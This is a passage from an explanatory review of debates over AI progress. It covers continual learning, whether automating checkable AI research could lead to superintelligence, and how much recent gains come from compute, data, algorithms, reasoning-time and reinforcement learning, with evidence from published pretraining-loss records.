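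AI may be able to do more of this work itself. Patel now argues that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in the subject. Ng is optimistic either way and expects progress to stay rapid even without a breakthrough, through gradual improvements helped by the limited generalisation that models already show.

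### Reed on skills that models cannot practise

Reed thinks that even if AI did take over AI research, superintelligence would not soon follow, because a model needs practice to become good at most things and AI companies don't have the data to provide it. Many people expect it sooner, even if the AI rarely works outside the data centre.

Programming is unusual because the internet contains a great deal of the work itself, including millions of programs on the code-sharing website GitHub. Nothing similar exists for negotiating with an armed group or raising money from investors. For most jobs other than programming, the internet contains descriptions and advice. Models can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion, for example, but Reed thinks the training that taught them to do so is poorly suited to winning.

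Future AI may learn much more from each example, but Reed argues that this doesn't help if there are no examples. Researchers could use simulations, but they would need to know whether success in a simulation means success in reality. Reed notes that even in programming, the maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Business is even harder to simulate, because what customers want often becomes clear only when somebody offers them a product. On this account, AI that improved itself against tests alone would get better at tests while only seeming to approach superintelligence. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

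Reed is most convincing about tasks whose success depends on how other people respond, such as winning an election. The argument is weaker for engineering, where physics can supply much of the feedback, and for any work where existing skills carry over. Reed has seen no convincing evidence that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over well, and the argument depends mainly on the assumption that they don't.

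Companies can also collect real experience without waiting for the whole economy to adopt AI. One reader replied that companies could start in industries where deployment is easy, and that AI's ability to generalise might then improve suddenly. Reed also expects companies to enter industries one at a time and gather data as they go. So even if Reed is right, superintelligence would still arrive, but later and with more warning for outsiders.

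### Learning on the job

The examples of the biologist and the video editor both concern continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills through experience. A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected and is much better at the job after six months. An AI company normally stops updating a model's weights before release. The model can use what is in the current conversation, and the software around it can save notes for later, but its work for one customer doesn't usually change the weights.

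Karpathy discussed this weakness in an interview with Patel in late 2025. As *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) paraphrases it, models lack continual learning and any process of reflection, and their answers vary too little. Karpathy didn't expect larger models or reinforcement learning on more kinds of task to fix these problems, and thought that fixing them would require new algorithms. People seem to learn intellectual work more deliberately than by repeating attempts and receiving a score.

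At least two ways around the problem don't require a model to learn as a person does. A model could become so good at using notes and recent experience that its weights rarely need to change. The reader who replied to Patel thought practice in enough different environments might produce this. Companies could also update the weights more often, perhaps every month or week, using what many copies had learned. Notes probably work better for facts, such as which manager must approve an invoice, than for skills like recognising a cell. Frequent updates could teach such skills, but customers would have to share their data, and one company's experience might be of little use to another.

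In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that matching people's ability to learn this way might take another five to ten years. Reed doubts that AI researchers inside a data centre could develop it quickly, because they would need a wide range of real problems to compare learning methods. Some tests would be possible without deployment, though, such as one Patel has since proposed that measures how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

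### Who holds the moderate and strong versions

Ng holds a moderate version of this view, dismissing claims that language models will lead to AGI within a few years but leaving room for breakthroughs that would make progress less piecemeal. In September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction from AI were mostly science fiction (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). That comment was about risk and gives no sign that Ng has changed position on how models improve.

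Wei is optimistic about checkable work and predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The rule doesn't cover whether current methods are limited on other work.

Karpathy came closest to the strong version in the interview with Patel, where he argued that more scale and more reinforcement learning would not supply the missing abilities. He has since joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude's pre-training with AI*. This suggests he is confident that current models are useful for research, but he could still think they need new algorithms, which such research might find. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* interprets his more recent comments as meaning that nearly everything can eventually be automated,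 in an order determined mostly by how easy each task is to check.

Reed holds a strong version of this view about AI that improves itself in isolation, but thinks that with enough deployment, superintelligence is possible and the world will almost certainly look very different within 50 years. Reed's essay appeared in May 2026. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covered well-scoped tasks, so it doesn't contradict Reed's claim about the rest of the economy.

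Patel's forecast has changed most. In December 2025, Patel thought that training on checkable tasks would not produce AGI without much better continual learning, and expected AGI in the next decade or two. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but still describes current models as narrow. The forecast changed because Patel now thinks a narrow system could achieve more if it was good at AI research.

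## The view that progress on checkable work is enough

AI that does badly at most jobs could still lead to superintelligence soon if it does one job very well, namely improving AI. Patel made this argument in November 2026, while still holding that models are worse than people at almost everything and learn poorly on the job. It has four premises:

1. AI has reached or passed human level on some well-scoped problems whose answers a computer can check.
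2. AI research consists largely of problems like these.
3. Once AI takes over this research, it will make as much progress in a year as people made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
4. The systems at the end of that year will be as general as people are, and will soon beat the best experts in every field.

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 rests on these premises. Patel thinks AI might match the best AI researchers within a couple of months, and experts in every other field as early as 2027.

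Few people now dispute that AI is very good at checkable problems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that reinforcement learning could produce expert performance given the right feedback, but that this had been conclusively shown only in mathematics and competitive programming. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. An important qualification is that the problem was well-scoped, meaning that somebody else had already stated it precisely and decided it was worth solving.

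### Why a working recipe is enough in AI research

Many mathematicians think proofs are not the main point of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject, not just what will happen. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

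AI companies want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a recipe without knowing why it works. Patel notes that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Trying thousands of small changes to a training recipe could be very valuable, even though working through as many minor conjectures would add little to mathematics.

*Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Yuan, 2026) proposes such a change to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In one test, a modified model with 2.8 billion parameters matched or beat a model with 12 billion, while using about 2% more computation than the ordinary 2.8-billion version. A company could adopt the change based on such measurements alone, after checking that the saving persists in much larger models.

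### How researchers could have found the transformer earlier

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Douglas thinks they could have invented it two years earlier, and Patel uses this to show what a persistent search might achieve.

Before the transformer, the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. They are slow to train because each step depends on the one before, and they tend to lose details from early in the sentence. A mechanism called attention lets the network use information from any word directly. For each word, it gives the other words weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information they carry. In 2014 researchers added attention to a recurrent translation network. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence.

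A patient search could have reached the same design through small changes:

1. Remove the recurrence. The network can now process all the words at once, so training is much faster. But attention alone ignores word order, so the network can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and its translations get worse.
2. Add a signal that marks each word's position. The translations improve again.
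3. Stack more layers. Deep networks are hard to train, so borrow the shortcuts between layers, called residual connections, that researchers developed for recognising images.
4. Try variations, such as several sets of attention weights side by side, and keep whichever score best.

Researchers can improve a translation network without a theory of language, because an automatic score that compares its output with human translations shows whether each change helped. The standard version of the 2017 transformer took about 12 hours to train on eight chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, testing 1,000 variations would cost about $190,000.

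This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, since it includes only the changes that worked. Two years may also be too generous, because someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent substitutes for residual connections, which appeared in December 2015, and layer normalisation, which appeared in July 2016. By the summer of 2016, however, the main parts were available in different areas of the field, and Patel thinks AI is already extremely good at combining ideas from different areas.

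### How much of AI research a computer can check

Pretraining loss is the clearest example of a reliable check. Researchers give a model text it did not see in training and record the probability *p* it assigns to each correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Nobody has to judge the answers, and the score is hard to game as long as the text stays out of the training data.

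Computers can also measure training speed and the cost of each answer. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) agrees that much of the work of building and running models is easy to verify. Lambert thinks AI could plausibly automate pretraining research on the current class of models in two to three years.

Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that choosing the measure is most of the work, because somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't game. In reply, Patel pointed to pretraining loss and suggested other measures, including how many open mathematical problems an AI can solve, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, and whether one trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

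This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for the rest of AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Researchers have to measure that difference with benchmarks, which are easier to game.

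The relativity test would probably be too hard to guide research. Text from before 1700 lacks most of the physics and geometry that Einstein relied on, so every model might fail for years. The video game test is more promising because it measures how quickly a system learns, but success at games may still be weak evidence of ability at other work. Erdil, for instance, expects AI to beat any video game many years before it achieves full automation.

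Wu also thought Patel had skipped over the difficulty of getting good data. Patel's answer draws on an experiment by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Patel attributes the data gains mainly to filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can themselves improve.

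That answers part of the objection, but the experiment also shows a problem with relying on loss. Patel and Han could not use loss, the most convenient check, to compare models trained on different datasets, even though data was the source of most of the progress. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. A company can partly avoid this problem by testing every model on private text, as OpenAI does with its own code. The experiment also covered only pretraining, at a scale about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, so it provides little evidence about the practice tasks that companies buy for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, many researchers consider these tasks poor, though Lambert thinks much of the problem is fixable.

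Researchers who run only small experiments can also miss good ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Anyone who tested it only at the small scale might discard it. Davidson thinks such methods make an intelligence explosion only slightly less likely, given how companies probably measure their progress. But it can take a long time to discover that such a method works. Researchers had many of the main ideas for training neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but computers and datasets weren't large enough for most of the field to see how well the ideas worked until about 2012. A Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discusses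 how verifying a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century.

### Whether AI could fit six years of progress into one

GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel is predicting that progress will become about six times as fast. Some of the earlier progress came from a huge increase in computing power, which AI researchers could not repeat in a year just by thinking faster. Better algorithms and data would have to make up the difference.

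If AI does part of the work instantly and the remaining share *s* proceeds at its old speed, the whole process becomes 1/*s* times as fast. A sixfold speed-up would therefore require AI to do at least about 83% of the work. AI can often do in minutes what would have taken hours, but the blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of only about 50%. By the same formula, AI would produce that gain by instantly doing a third of the work. The remaining work includes thinking of theorems and making the results clear. AI companies could gain more because they could reorganise their research around AI more thoroughly than one person can, and dynomight thinks mathematics could go much faster even with a person involved.

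The slow part of AI research may be judging which experiments to run and what to conclude from unclear results. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. Experiments would then be much easier to run, and good ideas would matter more than good execution. The transformer example suggests that a large enough search can replace some of this judgement, at least when a test takes 12 hours on eight chips. When a test takes weeks on a large cluster, a company can run only a few and has to choose them well.

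Improvements may also become harder to find. Lambert thinks companies will capture the easy efficiency gains within a few years, after which models will run close to the limits of current chips. There may be no similar limit on how well an AI can learn, since people learn many things from far fewer examples than models need. But we can't tell from past success how many good training methods remain or how much searching it will take to find them. This uncertainty seriously weakens the prediction that six years of progress will fit into one.

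OpenAI's recent pretraining results could be an early sign of such a speed-up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of the pace on well-scoped tasks, is also far below sixfold.

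### Whether faster AI research would produce general ability

Patel expects broad ability mainly because learning methods are general even when the systems they produce are narrow. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, but it is also good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and these models are now useful in many fields. GPT-6 still can't do many ordinary jobs, but Patel thinks it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3. Another jump of that size might leave few jobs that AI can't do.

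This is a stronger argument than the claim that skills carry over. Practice at mathematics may not make a model better at law, but a training method developed on mathematics might also work on legal problems. The model would still need legal problems to practise on. The transformer could learn to generate images because people had already collected millions of them. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also paid experts to write examples and learned from a growing number of users, and an AI working inside a data centre couldn't speed up all of that sixfold. Patel's reply about data covers pretraining, where filtering and synthetic text can help a lot. It doesn't solve Reed's problem of how to get feedback on negotiating or running a business.

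Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines often expect the delay at exactly this stage, and finds that generally plausible. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research would not change the minds of people with this view. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI. Lambert accepts that AI will automate much of the research but doesn't expect it to make models dramatically different in nature.

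The gap would be much easier to close if automated research produced a way for AI to learn from as few examples as people do. A company could then teach a model a new job with the data from one workplace. Tests such as the unfamiliar video game would help researchers notice such a method, but nobody knows whether a long series of small, measurable improvements would lead to one.

### How narrow progress could still mean an early date

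One reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day. Jim had such a job and had seen nothing like the progress the essay described. Patel agreed that current models can't automate most office work, but said the argument only requires AI to become good enough at AI research.

This reply succeeds, because Jim's experience is what one would expect if AI is improving mainly at checkable work. It also means that people in ordinary workplaces might see little warning, so the most informative evidence would have to come from AI companies. Jim's point still partly applies there, because a model that misunderstands vague requests in an office may also misunderstand them in a laboratory.

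Someone can therefore believe without contradiction that recent progress has mainly made AI more useful and that superintelligence is near. They might attribute nearly all the gains of 2025 and 2026 to targeted training, automatic checks and better software, and still expect those gains to be enough to automate AI research. Evidence that models reason poorly about unfamiliar problems would then affect their forecast less, unless it showed that AI research needs that kind of reasoning.

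The forecast would still depend on every premise holding. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that AI excels at checkable problems, an 80% chance that AI research is checkable enough to automate, a 60% chance that automation would then compress six years of progress into one, and a 60% chance that the result would master other fields. The chance that all four hold is about 27%. If the last figure were 30% instead, it would be about 14%. Superintelligence could also arrive in other ways, so these figures are not its total probability.

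A premise can also be partly right. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of these changes but not their direction. If automation only doubled the pace of progress, the six years of progress that Patel expects in one year would take three years.

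## How much of the gain comes from compute, algorithms, data and thinking time

Apart from improving the harness, a company can raise its next model's scores in four main ways. It can use more computing power in training, find training methods that use that power more efficiently, train on better data, or let the finished model think for longer. Each has a different limit. For example, the supply of chips restricts computing power, while longer thinking makes every answer more expensive. Forecasters who expect recent trends to continue therefore need to know which of the four has produced those trends.

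### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers use "software progress" to mean improvements in algorithms and data. They measure it by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If reaching 60% on a benchmark took 10^24 arithmetic operations last year and takes 10^23 now, software has become ten times as efficient. Multiplying this gain by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in effective compute, so a company that also tripled its compute would have 30 times as much effective compute.

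Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, collected estimates of software progress in language models. The central estimates run from about 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges extending from 1.1 to 300 times. The range is so wide partly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used, and partly because the methods are fragile. In the simplest method, a researcher picks a score, finds models that reached it at different dates, and fits a line to their training compute. With few models, the result can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, software would become 5^12, or about 244 million, times as efficient.

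The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which uses more data but needs more assumptions. Ho did this in an earlier paper, assuming that every company has equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that some companies have better software than others, so the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Both methods mostly miss improvements in reinforcement learning, because there is little public data on the compute it uses. Both will overstate progress if companies have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

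Ho's own best guess, which includes reinforcement learning, is that software becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If an ability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models and actual training compute stays the same, software improvements would take three years to make up the difference at Ho's best guess, ten years at the bottom of the range, and less than two at the top.

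### The case that data explains most of it

Ho found the high estimates suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between their designs don't seem nearly large enough to explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from data. According to Millidge, the most important algorithmic advances of the previous three years were reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and an extra stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Both depend on having the right datasets. The other main advances, such as better ways to keep training stable, had far smaller effects than better data.

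Companies used to train models on fairly raw web pages. They now filter this text heavily and add synthetic text written by other models, often for particular tasks. A smaller model can also learn directly from a larger one's outputs (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of the compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times. But this leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore make software progress look very fast without helping a company build a model better than every existing one. Ho notes that some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

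In Patel and Han's experiment, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better training recipes a 3.7-fold gain. This supports Millidge on the relative importance of data, but it does much less to explain the size of the total gain. With both improvements together, efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two results. At the rate of Ho's central estimate, a 15-fold gain would take little more than a year.

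Patel and Han give several reasons why progress at leading companies may look different. Small models can't absorb much, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to training recipes were valuable because they made larger runs possible, and a method that keeps a huge run stable might do nothing for a small one. The experiment also didn't test synthetic data or material from paid experts, which may be among the most important data improvements of the past two years.

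### The case for a few changes that pay off at larger scale

Ho's earlier paper estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with 21.7 times if their effects had simply multiplied.

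Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements that matter more in larger training runs. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and compared them with similarly small LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before the transformer. In the version of the results Ho describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. The paper's current version gives 7.9 and 29 times, at two levels of loss. Later refinements to the transformer helped about as much at every size tested.

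A second change, in how to divide compute between model size and data, also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, researchers advised companies to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, another group found that companies should increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

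In Ho's account, the total gain exceeds 20,000 times if the transformer's trend is extended to 10^23 operations. The current paper extrapolates to compute levels typical of 2023 and estimates a gain of 3,360 times. The transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from using these two at ever larger scale.

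The extrapolation is very long, though, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the trend has to hold for another six orders of magnitude to reach 10^23. If 30 times more compute tripled the transformer's advantage instead of quadrupling it, the advantage at 10^23 operations would be about 70% smaller. The results also imply progress of only 2.23 times a year at that scale, well short of Ho's best guess. Because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed type of text, their method would miss many benefits of better data, which show up when a model attempts useful tasks. Millidge could therefore be right about those benefits without contradicting their findings on loss.

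If efficiency gains depend on scale, they will slow when companies can no longer expand their training runs, and automated researchers will find it harder to speed up progress without more chips. Gains from better data might not have that limit. Ho thinks data better explains why models improved in the year before the essay, when training compute grew little.

Later evidence also points to large gains without enormous training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less. These included the most capable models available, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In September 2026 the company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about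 a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $500,000. The compute was roughly half of what GPT-3's pretraining used. Neither example separates the effect of data from that of algorithms, but together they make it hard to attribute recent progress mainly to bigger runs. Companies still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### How much comes from thinking time

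Estimates of training efficiency leave out inference compute, which a model uses while answering. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the recent gains had come from it. Part of his evidence came from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about a third to about two thirds. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning improved scores about half as steeply, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

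If Ord is right, progress could quickly become expensive, because longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. Scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might keep rising even after the best results become too expensive for ordinary work.

The gains from thinking time and training are hard to separate, however. A model that hasn't learned to notice its own mistakes may gain little from writing ten times as much. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use the extra time well, so part of the gain from longer thinking comes from training. One estimate in Ho's collection is that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on tests of science and mathematics.

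Higher spending on each task can also be sustainable if the tasks are worth more. Suppose a model uses $5 of compute to do a job that would take a person one hour and cost $100. Its successor does an eight-hour job, worth $800, for $40. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but in both cases the AI costs 5% as much as the person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress was affordable in this way. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of the runs doubles faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. If it doesn't, longer thinking may explain part of the progress without making it unsustainable.

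The timing doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months of 2024, just as its capability index started rising faster. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's pace of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. This would fit if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if its large-scale effort came later.

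### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning can make a model's first answer more reliable either by teaching the model something new or by making it more likely to give an answer it could already produce. To distinguish between these, researchers let the model try each problem many times, before and after training, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

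*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested open models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when they had one attempt at each problem. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones.

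In a made-up example, a model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2% before training. Training raises its success rate on A to 80% but makes it rely so heavily on one approach that it never solves B.

| | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

Most users would much prefer the trained model. But it can no longer solve one of the two problems, and training didn't enable it to solve any that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues found that with distillation, by contrast, a smaller model could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

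One reply is that some of the base models' successes were luck. Competition problems often have short numerical answers, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts.

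Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This is the best direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability, though the gains were largest where the base model had been weak.

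When a task is long, making a model more likely to give answers it can already give can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises that rate to 99%, it will finish about 37% of its attempts, even though it could already do every step. The earlier model could match this only with tens of thousands of attempts and some way to recognise the good one, which few workplaces have.

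The experiments by Yue and colleagues are good evidence that short reinforcement learning runs mostly make models more reliable at things they can already do. They are weaker evidence about the leading companies' models, which are much larger and trained with far more reinforcement learning. The experiments also suggest that the quality of the base model matters a great deal, since it largely determines which abilities reinforcement learning can build on.

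### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders could only guess how quickly base models were improving until late 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's abilities come mostly from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mainly put those abilities to use. Although publishing the losses risked helping competitors, Pachocki did so partly so that companies could agree on limits to development.

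OpenAI measures a model's loss on the company's private code, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, they have trusted this test for years and joke that a model is its loss on that code.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40%, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

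Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is quite uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10 times.

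This is strong evidence against the claim that only later training and tools are improving, because OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning begins and without a harness. Thinking for longer doesn't lower the loss either, so something about pretraining must have improved, at least for predicting code.

The people who credit better data could still be right, since better data is one of the main ways to lower pretraining loss. The record also doesn't show how much OpenAI gained from using more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as proof that pretraining never stopped mattering, but would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. On a chart by date, a model that improved because it was ten times larger looks the same as one that improved because of a discovery.

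### What a test on OpenAI's own code can't show

Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so the loss might have fallen much less on other text, such as law or history, than on code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that this made little difference for models with public weights. Those that predicted code well generally predicted web pages and other text well too. OpenAI's models may be different, especially if the company concentrated on code in 2026. If the test includes code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, newer models might also predict that style more easily.

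The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose one model divides a program into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. Another predicts the whole program equally well but divides it into 900 longer tokens, so its average loss is 1.01 and it looks worse. OpenAI switched to longer tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the chart shows, and the acceleration in 2026 was smaller than it appears. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test uses only a small amount of text.

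For the same reason, OpenAI's losses aren't directly comparable with another company's. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

The trend in another company's losses is still a useful check. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses two weeks after OpenAI's, and they give only modest support for a sudden acceleration, with nothing like a sevenfold jump. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, to 0.225 for an unreleased model by November.

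This makes it more plausible that OpenAI was partly catching up after two years of trouble with pretraining, as gw suggests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, when the curve turns down, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A one-time catch-up would still be a real improvement in the models, but forecasters shouldn't expect improvement to continue at the same rate.

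### How capability changes when the loss does not

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens to a model afterwards. 机器之心 reports losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
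| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Lorica attributes much of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was less capable. These comparisons are strong evidence that most progress in 2024 and early 2025 came after pretraining. By late 2026, the best models from both companies had much lower losses and much higher scores, so better pretraining probably contributed too.

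Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open models. Ivanov's estimate is therefore that about 52% of the pace would have remained without any improvement in loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

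This is probably the most useful estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining, but it doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, thinking time and other changes. Open models may also have improved by training on the outputs of stronger closed models, which the leading companies can't do to the same extent. Ivanov isn't sure how well the result applies to those companies.

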